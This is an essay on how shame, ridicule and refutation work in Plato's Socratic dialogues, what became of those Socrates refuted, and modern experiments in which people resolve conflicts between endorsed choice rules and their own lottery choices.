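Polus objects to step 2 in broken grammar, which Plato seems to have used on purpose to show how agitated Polus is. Polus says Gorgias was ashamed not to agree, since nobody would deny knowing what is just and being able to teach it. He thinks it was bad taste for Socrates to lead the conversation there. Callicles later adds that people would have been indignant if Gorgias had refused to teach justice, and a teacher looking for pupils has reason to avoid that.

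Shame explains step 2 at most. The weakest inference is in step 3, since a man can learn what justice requires and still cheat his neighbour. Gorgias could have kept his respectable answer and avoided the contradiction by rejecting the comparison with builders and musicians. He accepted it at once, and neither Polus nor Callicles claims that he did so out of shame.

It is also unclear whether Gorgias was hiding a different opinion. In a review of Christina Tarnopolsky's *Prudes, Perverts, and Tyrants* (2010), a book on shame in the *Gorgias*, Moore cites James Doyle's view that Gorgias doesn't really know what he thinks here, so we can't call him either sincere or insincere. Moore adds that Rachel Barney reaches a similar conclusion. The text supports them, since Gorgias says only that he *supposes* the pupil will learn justice from him, and he had not mentioned teaching it until Socrates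 asked. Shame may have helped him form an opinion on the spot, much as Charmides seems to have done when asked about temperance.

Even an insincere concession would reveal a good deal about how much Gorgias values approval, though little about his view of justice. He had boasted that rhetoric gives a man power over everyone else in his city and lets him make slaves of the doctor and the trainer. *The Fear and Shame of Socratic Dialogue*, a dissertation on Plato, argues that Socrates uses shame to expose the orator as a servant of his audience. If Polus is right about why Gorgias agreed, then Gorgias couldn't give an unpopular answer in front of a crowd.

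### Callicles' charge and Socrates' answer

Callicles says that a man who is ashamed to say what he thinks is forced to contradict himself. This is a serious charge against the elenchus because it means that Socrates could refute someone whose beliefs are consistent. Suppose Polus believes that doing injustice is neither worse nor more shameful than suffering it. If shame makes him say that doing injustice is more shameful, while his other answers express what he thinks, his answers will conflict even though his beliefs are consistent.

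Socrates himself says that Gorgias and Polus contradicted themselves out of modesty "in face of a large company", and later jokes that this is how he upset them. Later still, he says that what both men conceded out of shame was true. That doesn't answer the charge that they were insincere, because a person can say something true out of embarrassment without believing it.

Another of Socrates' remarks supports Callicles. When Callicles praises a life of unrestrained desire, Socrates commends him for saying plainly what other people think but are unwilling to say, though he had earlier told Polus that everyone really believes doing injustice is worse than suffering it. Socrates may only be flattering Callicles to keep him talking. But if he means it, he accepts that shame hides people's opinions about how to live, and an elenchus that relies on answers given out of shame will miss those opinions.

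### Callicles and the catamite

Callicles thinks that most people call indulgence disgraceful to hide that they are too weak to satisfy their desires. Someone who believes this shouldn't be ashamed of any pleasure, and Socrates looks for one that will embarrass Callicles.

Socrates first tries a story about two men with jars of wine, honey and milk. One man's jars are sound, so he can rest once he has filled them. The other's leak, and he has to refill them day and night. Callicles is unmoved and says that the man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone.

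Socrates then urges Callicles not to be bashful and asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching it all his life. Callicles is annoyed but says yes. Socrates asks whether this holds only for scratching one's head, and works up to the life of catamites, men who took the passive role in sex with other men, which Athenians despised in a grown citizen. He asks whether such a life isn't shameful and wretched, or whether Callicles will dare to call these men happy if they get what they want. Callicles asks Socrates whether he isn't ashamed to bring up such things. Socrates replies that Callicles raised the subject himself by saying that people who enjoy themselves are happy whatever they enjoy.

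Callicles is plainly embarrassed, but he keeps his thesis that the pleasant and the good are the same, if only for consistency. Socrates then argues against it in two ways.

Socrates argues that faring well and faring badly are opposites, like health and disease. A man's eyes can't be healthy and diseased at once, and he can't lose the health and the disease together. But a thirsty man who is drinking feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking at the same time, and both stop together. So pleasure isn't the same as faring well, nor pain the same as faring badly. Callicles says he can't follow these subtleties. Gorgias urges him to go on and assures him that his reputation is not at stake.

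The other argument is about cowards. Callicles agrees that people are good because good things are present in them, that brave and wise men are good, and that cowards and fools are bad. He also agrees that cowards enjoy the enemy's retreat about as much as brave men do, or perhaps more. If pleasure is the good, the coward is at least as good as the brave man. At this point Callicles says he has been joking.

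Callicles could have defended his thesis by saying that pleasure makes a life good while courage makes a man good, and that Socrates had confused the two. He abandoned it instead, perhaps because he couldn't bear to rank cowards with the brave or because he was tired of the questions.

Tarnopolsky explains the sequence by what Callicles honours. In Moore's summary, Callicles doesn't honour ascetics, so the story of the jars can't shame him. He does honour brave warriors and political leaders, so he would be ashamed to praise the catamite's life, but just as ashamed to lose to Socrates. Only the example of the coward makes him withdraw his thesis. This is a good explanation, and it shows that shame can make an answerer drop his thesis or, if he is ashamed of losing, defend it for longer.

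### Shame as a guide to what someone values

Charles Kahn and Richard McKim see shame as evidence of what a man really values, including values that his stated opinions leave out. On this reading, Polus conceded what he really believed, and had only been pretending to admire tyrants. A definition that Moore quotes from *In Defense of Shame* (2012), by Julien Deonna, Raffaele Rodogno and Fabrice Teroni, helps explain how shame could reveal a man's values. They hold that we feel shame when we take something about ourselves to be the very opposite of a value that we think makes demands on us, and to show that we can't live up to that value even minimally. If so, a man can't be ashamed of failing a standard he doesn't accept.

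Callicles' reactions fit this quite well. He had said that rulers should be manly and should not falter through softness of soul, and that putting up with injustice is fit only for a slave. Athenians regarded both the catamite and the coward as failures of manliness, so his discomfort suggests that his thesis left out something he cares about besides pleasure. A simpler explanation of the catamite episode, though, could be that Callicles cared only about what the listeners would think of him. He also values his good name, so his embarrassment alone doesn't show which value he felt he was betraying.

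Jessica Moss makes a stronger claim for shame. As *Shame as a Tool for Persuasion in Plato's Gorgias* (Futter, 2009) describes her view, Socrates shames people into agreement instead of reasoning them into it, and he is right to do so. She thinks shame acts as a moral sense that puts a person in touch with his deep convictions, and that it can dislodge intuitive moral beliefs that reason cannot. Moss's dissertation, *Pleasure, Persuasion and the Good in Plato's "Gorgias"* (2004), explains why Socrates might need such help. People like to have their values confirmed. Rhetoric gratifies this desire, while Socrates' questions frustrate it, so his method benefits people but fails to persuade them. Moss thinks Plato looked for a remedy in spirit, the part of the soul that he later described as caring about honour.

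Futter rejects each of Moss's points about shaming. He stresses the danger that Polus and Callicles complained of, that shame can make people say what they don't believe. If shame tends to do this, Socrates can't use it to improve people by argument.

The example of the catamite raises two difficulties for Moss. First, it embarrassed Callicles more openly than anything else in the discussion of pleasure, yet he kept his thesis. Second, most readers today would call the Athenian contempt for such men a prejudice, and if it was one, his shame misled him. Moss could reply that a moral sense makes mistakes, as eyesight does, but then Socrates would need another way to check it, and the obvious way is argument.

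Other scholars divide shame up instead of defending or condemning it as a whole. Tarnopolsky distinguishes three kinds:

- *Flattering* shame is the wish to avoid a bad reputation at all costs. It keeps speakers from telling their listeners anything painful, even when it is true. *Plato and the Politics of Shame*, Tarnopolsky's dissertation, adds that speaker and audience are both protecting a public image of the just and rational citizen.
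- *Socratic* shame is the pain of having an elenchus expose one's own contradictions.
- *Platonic* shame adds an attractive picture of a better life, often through a myth, so that the person has something to move towards.

Gorgias' concession fits flattering shame well, since no respectable teacher could admit to leaving justice out of his lessons. Yet Tarnopolsky thinks Gorgias benefited from the shame, because he stays, asks questions and encourages Callicles to continue. Moore objects that this doesn't show shame did him any good. Gorgias may simply have been curious and good-natured. Moore also doubts that showing people an attractive way of life counts as shaming them at all, and it does look more like ordinary teaching.

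*Shame in the Gorgias* (2024), a chapter in J. Clerk Shaw's collection *Plato's Gorgias*, describes levels of shame: it can be sensitivity to other people's opinions, a sign of the values one is committed to, or a possible step towards understanding what is really good. The chapter allows these levels to overlap, which suits Callicles better than separate kinds would, because he could be worried about the listeners and troubled by his own standards at the same time. But a questioner can't tell from this alone which of the two produced a particular answer.

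### Ridicule

Levy (2013), in *Socrates vs. Callicles*, argues that accounts of the elenchus have overlooked Socrates' use of ridicule. The Greek word *katagelastos* ("ridiculous") occurs eight times in the *Gorgias*, always in the conversation with Callicles. Callicles uses it four times in his opening speech to mock grown men who still do philosophy, and Socrates uses it four times towards the end, when he is answering that speech.

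The last use comes in an argument about doctors. Socrates asks Callicles to suppose that the two of them were thinking of applying to be public physicians. They would first have to ask whether they had ever cured anyone, and if they hadn't, it would be ridiculous to apply. Callicles agrees. Socrates then points out that Callicles is just starting a career in public life, and asks him to name one citizen he has made better. Callicles doesn't name anyone, and says instead that Socrates loves to win.

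Levy considers the ridicule part of the test. Callicles learns from the inconsistency that his beliefs conflict, and from the ridicule that he can't sensibly go on acting as before. Levy adds that Socrates could have whispered to Callicles if he had only wanted to point out an inconsistency, but that he spoke in public to shame him.

Levy is right that Socrates cares about how Callicles lives as well as what he says. The point about whispering is weaker. Callicles mocked first, and he had sneered at philosophers for whispering in corners with three or four boys, so a private word would have proved him right. The argument about doctors also works without the word "ridiculous", since a man who wants to run a city should be able to say what good he has done. If the ridicule had any effect, it seems to have harmed the inquiry by turning Callicles' attention from his own qualifications to Socrates'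 motives.

### Thrasymachus blushes

In the first book of the *Republic*, Plato describes Thrasymachus's physical discomfort under questioning. Socrates argues that one doctor doesn't try to outdo another in prescribing food and drink, because both know what is right. Only an ignorant man tries to outdo everybody. Since the unjust man does this, he resembles the ignorant, while the just man resembles the wise. Thrasymachus agrees reluctantly, sweating heavily in the summer heat. Then Socrates sees him blush for the first time.

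People can't easily fake a blush, so it is better evidence of feeling than a "yes". But it doesn't show what Thrasymachus was ashamed of. He might have discovered that he cares about justice, or he might have minded losing an argument after so much boasting. The second seems more likely, because he then says that he disagrees and has an answer, but will only nod from now on. The argument was hardly strong enough to convert him anyway, since a tyrant who wants more money than everyone else isn't making the same mistake as an ignorant doctor.

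Some commentators think that Thrasymachus is more attached to justice than he realises. They argue that he keeps accusing Socrates of cheating, whereas a man who truly admired injustice would applaud a cheat. Marshall (2020), in *Why Does Socrates Shame Thrasymachus?*, replies that accusing a rival of cheating is one way of trying to beat him. That seems right, as even a card-sharp will protest when he catches someone else cheating.

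Marshall mainly argues that shaming is neither Socrates' chief aim nor his only tool besides argument. In the *Apology*, Socrates says he will shame anyone who falsely claims wisdom, but Marshall points out that he doesn't call this his goal. In the *Republic*, Marshall reads the shaming as a side effect of a larger plan. Thrasymachus thinks the questioner has power over the answerer, and he tries and fails to make Socrates answer. Glaucon and Adeimantus then get him to answer simply by saying that they favour justice but find the case for injustice hard to resist. Socrates hopes Thrasymachus will notice this and start to doubt both his skill at manipulating people and his low opinion of inquiry.

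The idea is attractive, but it requires Socrates to have foreseen what the two brothers would do. Yet as narrator of the *Republic*, he says he thought the discussion was over when Glaucon spoke up. Marshall is more convincing about why the shame was hard to avoid. Socrates could have been gentler, for instance by giving his own reasons instead of cross-examining Thrasymachus, but Thrasymachus had boasted so loudly that he would have lost face unless he won. Even a kinder questioner can't remove the part of the shame that comes from what the answerer has claimed for himself.

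### Shame as purification

Polus and Callicles complain about shame that produces a concession. Plato describes shame that follows a refutation in the *Sophist*, where a visitor from Elea explains how some people cure others of thinking they are wise. Their method is recognisably the elenchus, and the man they refute becomes angry with himself and gentler towards others. The visitor compares these questioners to doctors, who believe that food does the body no good until they have removed whatever is obstructing it. The questioners believe that teaching does the soul no good until they have brought the man to a sense of shame, which the English translation calls "modesty". They do this by removing the opinions that stand in the way. Afterwards he thinks he knows only what he does know. The visitor calls this the greatest of all purifications.

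Shame of this sort doesn't spoil the evidence, because the man has already given his answers. It also fits Benson's view that the elenchus reveals ignorance, since the man is ashamed of having claimed to know. But the visitor says that people who feel this shame get angry with themselves, whereas the best-known answerers, such as Callicles and Thrasymachus, get angry with Socrates. So did many of the men Socrates describes in the *Apology*.

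When a refutation fails to change the answerer, Candiotto (2014), in *Elenchos public et honte dans la troisième partie du Gorgias de Platon*, blames his attitude. He can accept his shame and use it to change, or hide it to protect his standing. If he hides it, the audience still sees the failures he won't admit and learns from them, which Candiotto calls an "outreach elenchus". The visitor in the *Sophist* says that listeners greatly enjoy the process. But an answerer who knows that others are enjoying his defeat has a strong reason to hide his shame, so the audience may prevent him from learning from the refutation.

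### Asking again without the audience

The dispute is partly about facts that a questioner could check. He could put the same question to the answerer again in private, some time later, and in front of different people. The rival accounts predict different results:

| What shame did | Asked in private | Asked later | Asked before a different audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made him say something he didn't believe | He takes it back | He takes it back, unless he is still protecting his reputation | He says what suits them |
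| Revealed a value he already had | He stands by it | He stands by it | He stands by it |
| Changed his mind | He stands by it, though he would have denied it beforehand | He stands by it | He stands by it |

To tell whether the conversation revealed a person's value or changed their mind, the questioner would also need to know what the person said in private before it began. Privacy isn't a perfect test either, because people imagine how others would judge them even when those others are absent. Crito is alone with Socrates in the prison when he says he will be ashamed if people think he valued his money above his friend.

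Upbringing alone could also produce a concession that passes all these tests. Callicles says society takes the strongest people young, like lion cubs, and trains them to believe in equality. If the training works, they will feel ashamed of wanting more than others even when nobody is watching.

Plato gives little of this evidence. He never shows Gorgias or Polus talking to Socrates in private. Socrates does say that he once overheard Callicles and three friends agree not to take philosophy too far. Callicles has just given him the same advice in public, and Socrates treats the agreement between the two as proof of Callicles' goodwill. This is the right sort of comparison between private and public statements, but it concerns the value of philosophy, not pleasure or injustice.

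Socrates criticizes Callicles for changing his position whenever the Athenian assembly, or the young man he is in love with, disagrees with him. If that is true, what Callicles tells Gorgias' listeners is a poor guide to what he would say to other audiences. But we have only Socrates' word for it, as Plato doesn't show Callicles in the assembly.

There is slightly more evidence about what happens later. Gorgias and Polus are both present when Callicles says they spoke out of shame, and neither takes back his concession. This seems to support their sincerity, but not by much, because to retract they would have had to say the shameful thing aloud to the same people. Callicles soon agrees again that the pleasant is different from the good. Yet he later admits that he isn't quite persuaded, and near the end, when Socrates asks him to speak frankly, he still recommends serving the Athenians' wishes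 over trying to improve them. Socrates thinks Callicles would be persuaded if they discussed the same questions more often and better, but Plato didn't write any further conversations between them.

Socrates holds himself to a stricter standard. He says he would be ashamed if someone convicted him of failing to keep himself from injustice, whether before many people, before a few or alone with one other person. The dialogue closes with a similar point, in a story about the afterlife. Living judges once tried people on the last day of their lives, still dressed in their finery and with witnesses to speak for them, and the judges made mistakes. So Zeus ordered that people be judged after death, naked and without their families.

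## What refutation leaves behind in the person refuted

Socrates says that refutation does people good, and Plato shows enough of the people he refutes for us to compare how they end up. In only seven of the 21 examinations that Benson counts does the answerer admit his ignorance. (The 21 include Hippias twice, once for each of the two dialogues named after him.)

The seven who admit ignorance are Charmides, Crito, Meno (a visiting aristocrat from Thessaly), Meno's slave, Ion (a professional reciter of Homer), Hippocrates (a young man eager to study with Protagoras) and, according to Benson, perhaps the general Nicias. None of the sophists or teachers of rhetoric, who had the most to lose, is among them. The setting also seems to matter. Three of the five cases in which nobody else takes part in the conversation end in an admission of ignorance, compared with only four of the other sixteen.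 This fits the complaint that an audience makes people defend themselves.

The table sets Crito and Nicias, who are among the seven, beside five of the other answerers:

| Answerer | What he says when his answers fail | What he does next |
|---|---|---|
| Euthyphro | He can't put what he has in mind into words | Tries again, then says he is in a hurry and leaves |
| Laches | He thinks he knows what courage is but can't express it | Advises two fathers to consult Socrates about their sons, and not himself or Nicias |
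| Nicias | He agrees that they haven't found what courage is | Plans to repair his definition later, with a friend's help |
| Crito | He can't answer because he doesn't understand | Hardly speaks again, and drops his plan for an escape |
| Gorgias | Nothing, because Polus interrupts | Listens, and encourages the others to go on |
| Polemarchus | He no longer knows what he meant | Gives up his thesis after more questions and sides with Socrates |
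| Callicles | Socrates seems right, but he doesn't quite believe him | Keeps his opinions about politics |

Euthyphro is the clearest failure. He has come to court to prosecute his father over the death of a labourer, certain that piety requires it. Finding that he can't say what piety is gives him a reason to wait, but Plato doesn't tell us whether he went ahead. Some six centuries later, the biographer Diogenes Laertius says Socrates talked him out of it, though Diogenes may only have been guessing from the dialogue.

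Crito does change his plans. But Benson points out that after Crito admits he can't answer, he replies to only three questions in the next four pages, while Socrates speaks for the Laws of Athens. Crito may have come to see that escaping would be wrong, or he may have seen that he couldn't change Socrates's mind.

Polemarchus benefits most from refutation, though he isn't among the seven people Benson counts as admitting ignorance. In the first book of the *Republic*, he defends the view that justice means helping friends and harming enemies. He gets confused but keeps the thesis. After further questioning, he agrees that a just man harms nobody and offers to fight for that view at Socrates' side. Counting only admissions of ignorance leaves out this kind of change, in which someone gains a new conviction.

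### Callicles, not quite persuaded

Callicles comes closest to agreeing just after Socrates argues that nobody wins great power in Athens without becoming like the Athenian people. In Lamb's translation, he says that Socrates seems right, though he can't tell how, but "I do not quite believe you." Socrates replies that a love of the people in Callicles' soul is resisting him, and that Callicles will believe if they examine the same questions more often and better.

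Even the extent of Callicles' agreement with Socrates is uncertain. Blackson (2023), in *Believing for Practical Reasons in Plato's Gorgias*, notes that the Greek can also mean that Callicles doesn't believe Socrates at all, although most translators prefer "not quite". Kaiser (2017), in *Argumentativ überwunden, aber nicht überzeugt?* ("Overcome by arguments, but not convinced?"), observes that readers often take the whole dialogue as a story of failure, since Callicles grows more indignant with each refutation.

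Scholars explain Callicles' resistance in different ways. Terence Irwin thinks Callicles may suspect a trick, and that going over the argument again would show him there isn't one. Raphael Woolf thinks Callicles doesn't care about consistency, because he believes whatever the people he is courting believe. Blackson attributes the resistance to wishful thinking. Callicles loves using rhetoric to get his way and would like to believe that this is the good life, so he accepts an argument that supports it without checking whether his other beliefs count against it. On this reading, repeated refutation would work because the pain of being wrong would eventually outweigh the pleasure of the belief.

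Blackson describes a familiar weakness, but his account makes the remedy look doubtful, because a man who drops a belief when defending it becomes unpleasant is still letting his comfort decide what he believes. Socrates could answer that the pain only stops Callicles from protecting his belief, and that the arguments then persuade him. But an observer would find it hard to tell whether repeated questioning had convinced a man or worn him down.

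Callicles' next responses fit wishful thinking better than suspicion of a trick, since he never looks for the mistake. He agrees, "if you like", that trying to please people is different from trying to improve them. He still thinks that Pericles and Themistocles were good statesmen, though Socrates argues that they merely gave the Athenians the harbours, walls and tribute they wanted. Socrates compares praising them to naming a baker, a cookery writer and a wine merchant when someone asks for good trainers of the body. He complains that he and Callicles keep returning to the same point. Callicles now accepts different general statements but still admires the same men, and his admiration is probably the better guide to what he values.

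### Meno and the numbing fish

Socrates argues that perplexity should help people learn, because nobody looks for knowledge until he discovers that he lacks it. The *Meno* tests this argument. Meno has made countless speeches about virtue and thinks they were very good, but after a few refutations he can't say what virtue is. He compares Socrates to the torpedo fish, an electric ray that numbs anyone who touches it. He says that his soul and tongue are numb, and that in a foreign city people would arrest Socrates as a wizard. Socrates accepts the comparison only if the fish is numb itself, because he says he perplexes others by being more perplexed than anyone.

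Socrates then invites Meno to search with him. Meno's first response to his own perplexity is to argue against searching. He asks how you can look for something if you don't know what it is, and how you would recognise it if you found it. Socrates replies that this argument would make people idle.

Socrates answers partly with the geometry lesson, in which a slave boy gets stuck and then reaches the right answer. Meno agrees that the boy wouldn't have looked for the answer while he thought he already knew it. This is plausible, but it shows at most that perplexity is necessary for inquiry, not that it is enough. The boy also had a drawing he could check and a questioner who knew the solution, and Meno has neither when the subject is virtue. After the lesson, Meno wants to discuss whether virtue can be taught, though he has admitted that he doesn't know what it is. As Benson (2015) notes in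 *Clitophon's Challenge*, he won't ask that question first.

Only two of Benson's seven, Meno and the slave, are questioned further after they recognise their ignorance. For the other five, we mostly can't tell whether the admission led to anything. *Conversations with the Torpedo Fish*, an article on the *Meno* and the *Symposium*, concludes that argument can paralyse people but can also reopen an inquiry, depending on how it works in each case, and the seven cases don't support a stronger conclusion.

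### Refutation as a sport

Refutation also affects the people who watch it. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says that the sons of the richest Athenians follow him because they enjoy hearing him examine people, and that they then examine others themselves. He mentions this to explain why he has so many enemies, and doesn't say what the habit does to the young men.

Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, a defence of Socrates, describes Alcibiades, not yet twenty, asking his guardian Pericles, the leading statesman of Athens, what a law is. Pericles says that it is whatever the assembled people approve and enact. Alcibiades gets him to say the same of what a ruling few or a tyrant enacts, and then to agree that forcing people without persuading them is violence rather than law. It follows that a tyrant's decrees aren't law unless he persuades the citizens, and that nothing the majority imposes on the rich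 without persuading them is law either. Pericles replies that he too was clever at such quibbles when he was young, and Alcibiades says he wishes he had met Pericles then.

A modern editor of the passage thinks that Xenophon probably made up the conversation, but that its argument is good. It raises a serious question about when a majority may coerce a minority. Alcibiades doesn't care about the answer; he wants to beat Pericles, and the method works just as well for that.

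### Losing convictions without finding better ones

In the seventh book of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates describe a worse result. A boy grows up in a rich household full of flatterers. As a man, he learns that the couple who raised him are not his parents, and he can't find his real ones. He used to respect the couple more than the flatterers, but now he respects the flatterers more, unless he has an unusually good character.

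The couple stand for the convictions about justice and honour that people absorb in childhood, and the flatterers stand for the pleasures those convictions kept in check. Someone asks a young man what is honourable, and he gives the answer he grew up with. His questioner refutes it, many times and in many ways, until he thinks what he called honourable is no more honourable than base. The same happens with justice and everything else he respected. If he can't find true principles to replace these convictions, he will live for pleasure.

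The story illustrates a practical danger of the elenchus. A contradiction doesn't show which belief is false, so each refutation gives the young man some reason to doubt every belief involved, and after enough of them he may stop trusting any of his beliefs. Socrates says that young men who have refuted many people and been refuted by many quickly come to disbelieve everything they once held true. He would therefore teach refutation only to people of steady character who are at least thirty, which would have excluded Charmides, and have them study it for five years.

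LibreTexts' *Abuses of Refutation* reads the passage as Socrates' attack on the sophists' practice of arguing to win. That reading fits the lads, whom he compares to puppies tearing at whoever comes near, better than it fits the story of the adopted son. "What is the honourable?" is the kind of question Socrates himself asks, and an honest questioner could do the same damage with it. Paul Shorey, who translated the *Republic*, rejects the historian George Grote's view that Plato had turned against his earlier dialogues. Shorey points out that Socrates often talks to boys in a simpler and more uplifting way, though he concedes that the *Charmides* might be an exception.

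### What comes next

In the *Clitophon*, a short dialogue that Plato may not have written, the Athenian politician Clitophon has heard Socrates rebuke people for caring about money and neglecting their souls. He responds as he should, agreeing with Socrates and wanting to know what to do about it.

Clitophon first questions Socrates' companions in Socrates' own style. Medicine, he says, produces both new doctors and health. Justice may produce new just people, but he asks what else it produces. The companions suggest the beneficial, the right, the useful and the profitable, which any skill could claim to produce. The best speaker among them says friendship in cities. He holds that friendship is always good, so he has to deny that the often harmful attachments of children and animals are friendships. He defines real friendship as agreement, by which he means shared knowledge, because people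 who share an opinion can do harm together. The bystanders object that doctors share knowledge too, and can say what it is about. Finally Clitophon asks Socrates, who tells him that justice is harming enemies and helping friends, but it later turns out that the just man harms nobody.

In the *Clitophon*, which Plato may not have written, Clitophon concludes that Socrates either doesn't know what justice is or won't say. He says Socrates is of untold value to people who don't yet care about virtue but "almost an actual hindrance" to those who do, and he plans to try Thrasymachus instead.

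Socrates does not reply to the challenge in the *Clitophon*. *Pseudodialogue in Plato's Clitophon* lists the possible explanations: the dialogue may be a serious attack on him, an unfinished draft, or a criticism too slight to need an answer. Moore (2014) sensibly points out that a text which stops before Socrates replies doesn't show that he had nothing to say. Benson thinks the challenge needs an answer whoever wrote it. The early dialogues' answer is to learn from somebody who knows, which Benson finds disappointing. Socrates has examined every reputedly wise person he could find, and none of them had this knowledge.

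In the *Meno*, Plato has Socrates try another method. He looks for a hypothesis that would settle whether virtue can be taught, and then tests it. If virtue is knowledge, it can be taught. Virtue is good, which suggests that it is knowledge. But then there should be people who teach it, and Socrates can't find any, so the question stays open. Meno has made some progress because he can now see what the answer depends on, though that would probably not have been enough to keep Clitophon from going to Thrasymachus.

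### Critias, Charmides and Alcibiades

Some of Socrates' companions turned out much worse than Clitophon. Critias led the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled Athens with Spartan backing in 404–403 BC and killed many of its people, including Polemarchus. Charmides helped govern the port of Piraeus under the Thirty, and he and Critias died fighting the democrats who overthrew the regime. Alcibiades, an Athenian general, defected to Sparta during a war. Xenophon answers an accuser who blamed Socrates for Critias and Alcibiades and said that nobody had done Athens more harm than those two.

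Xenophon replies that Critias and Alcibiades were extremely ambitious before they met Socrates, and that Socrates helped them control themselves for as long as they stayed with him. They left once they felt superior to the politicians of the day, and Xenophon adds that they disliked being questioned about their faults. Then Critias fell in with lawless men in Thessaly, and admirers spoiled Alcibiades.

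Xenophon was defending a man he admired, but his explanation is at least as good as the accuser's. Rich and ambitious young men had the leisure to follow Socrates, and they were also the most likely to lead an oligarchy. Plato sets the *Charmides* about twenty-five years before the Thirty took power, and Athens was at war for most of that time. To blame Socrates, we would need to know what became of similar men who never met him, and we would have to count his other companions. Chaerephon, who consulted the oracle about him, went into exile with the democrats. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says that he refused an order from the Thirty and might have been killed for it.

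Socrates' own defence in Plato's *Apology* has similar weaknesses. He points out seven fathers and brothers of his companions in court and asks why none of them accuses him. It is reasonable to judge him by how his companions turned out, but these relatives had come to support him, and Critias and Charmides were dead. Socrates also says that he isn't responsible for whether his listeners turn out well or badly, since he never taught them anything, but if so, he can't take credit for the good ones.

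Plato's first readers knew that Critias and Charmides had later taken part in the rule of the Thirty. In the *Charmides*, when Critias orders the young Charmides to go to Socrates every day, Socrates asks whether they mean to use force. Charmides says yes, since Critias commands it. The joke must have been uncomfortable for anyone who had lived under the Thirty, and Plato may have meant that the conversation did neither man any good. But he wrote the dialogue with hindsight, so we can't learn from it what refutation did to them.

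### Evidence from invented conversations

Every case so far is limited as evidence because Plato and a few others composed these scenes. Seven admissions in 21 examinations is a fact about Plato's writing, so it gives us no grounds for expecting a third of real people to admit their ignorance, or for thinking that they would do so more readily in private.

Plato admired Socrates and had reason to show his method working, so the many failures in the dialogues suggest that he had seen such failures or thought them likely. He may also have wanted them for the drama, or as a warning. Socrates says that perplexity will make people inquire, but Meno's reply, even if Plato invented it, shows that a perplexed person could instead conclude that inquiry is pointless.

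Plato also shows people reacting to refutation in different ways. Callicles accepts the steps but not the conclusion, Laches is sure that he knows something he can't state, and Crito falls silent. A researcher who questioned real people in this way would want to distinguish these reactions, and couldn't do so just by asking "Were you persuaded?"

### Where Socrates' own convictions came from

Socrates takes part in all these refutations and has very firm moral views. He would rather suffer injustice than do it, and he stays in prison to die because he thinks it would be wrong to escape. In the *Gorgias*, Plato has him say that "reasons of steel and adamant" seem to hold his conclusions in place. He adds that he doesn't know how these things stand, but that nobody he has met can say otherwise without being ridiculous.

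Socrates cites his record of refutations as support for his views, and repeated testing can support a belief if the tests are varied enough. The record would also explain why he is so much surer than the people he questions, since Polus saw his thesis fail once and Socrates says he has seen it fail every time. But Socrates asked most of the questions, so his own beliefs were tested less severely than other people's. Shortly before he described his arguments as steel and adamant, Callicles had stopped answering and Socrates had to supply the answers himself. The fact that his opponents look ridiculous is also weak evidence, because Callicles thinks philosophers look ridiculous too.

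Few of the people Socrates refutes end up sharing his views, which suggests that refutation alone does not lead to them. Polemarchus does come to agree that a just man harms nobody. Crito accepts that one must never do wrong in return, but he and Socrates had agreed on that long before.

Socrates's convictions must have started somewhere other than in refutation, because a refutation needs premises that the answerer already accepts. Polus probably learned from the people around him that doing injustice is shameful, and Socrates presumably did too. Religion also played a part, since Socrates says the god commanded his mission through oracles and dreams. Questioning could then have made his convictions firmer and much more demanding. Most Greeks grew up believing both that injustice is shameful and that a man should harm his enemies. Socrates could have found by questioning that these beliefs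 conflict, and he kept only the first.

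## Experiments that confront people with conflicts in their own values

Nobody recorded how Socrates kept one of two conflicting beliefs and dropped the other. Psychologists and economists have since confronted people with such conflicts, using control groups and written answers, and counted how many gave up each belief.

### Breaking a rule one has endorsed

The statistician Leonard Savage once reversed a preference that broke one of his own rules for rational choice, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Decades of experiments show that most people break such rules too, but not whether they would call their choice an error, as Savage did, or reject the rule.

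To tell these apart, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, through three stages that resemble an elenchus. Participants first said which general rules they wanted to follow when choosing between lotteries, which are gambles with stated chances of winning stated sums. One rule, transitivity, says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. Another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that if you would pick A from A, B and C, you should still pick A when C is not on offer. The experimenters might use an endorsed rule to make a paid choice on the participant's behalf, which gave participants a financial reason to answer sincerely, as Socrates required people to do.

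Participants then chose between lotteries that had led people in earlier studies to choose inconsistently. Finally, they saw each conflict on a screen, with the rule they had endorsed beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The wording was neutral, stating only that following the rule would have led to different choices.

Some people will agree to any rule an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". About 85 per cent of participants endorsed the standard rules, and about 10 per cent endorsed the reversed ones. People who endorsed a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't endorse it, a difference that could be due to chance.

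| Conflicts with | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, laboratory (468) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Reversed rules, laboratory (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| One standard rule, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its reverse, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Socrates' method depends on people caring about consistency. Participants resolved 60 per cent of the conflicts in the first row, which gives him some support. But he told Polus either to overturn what the two of them had said or to accept what followed, and in more than a third of cases these participants did neither. Some were probably tired, since in a version where refusing a rule cost a dollar, people left unresolved 33 per cent of the first conflicts they saw and 65 per cent of the last.

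When participants resolved a conflict between a standard rule and their choices, they kept the rule about four times out of five. The online results cast doubt on whether this supports Brickhouse and Smith's view that people give up whichever belief they hold less deeply. Online, 500 people considered a single rule, independence, under which someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule they had endorsed in 31 per cent of conflicts, whether that rule was independence or its reverse. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule. Those who scored above average did each about equally often.

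Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the people who changed their choices to fit the rule also responded faster, which could mean that they felt strongly about it. Deference would explain the speed just as well. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and changed them all to follow the rule. The rule settled a question that was still open for that person, so no deep belief had to override a shallow one.

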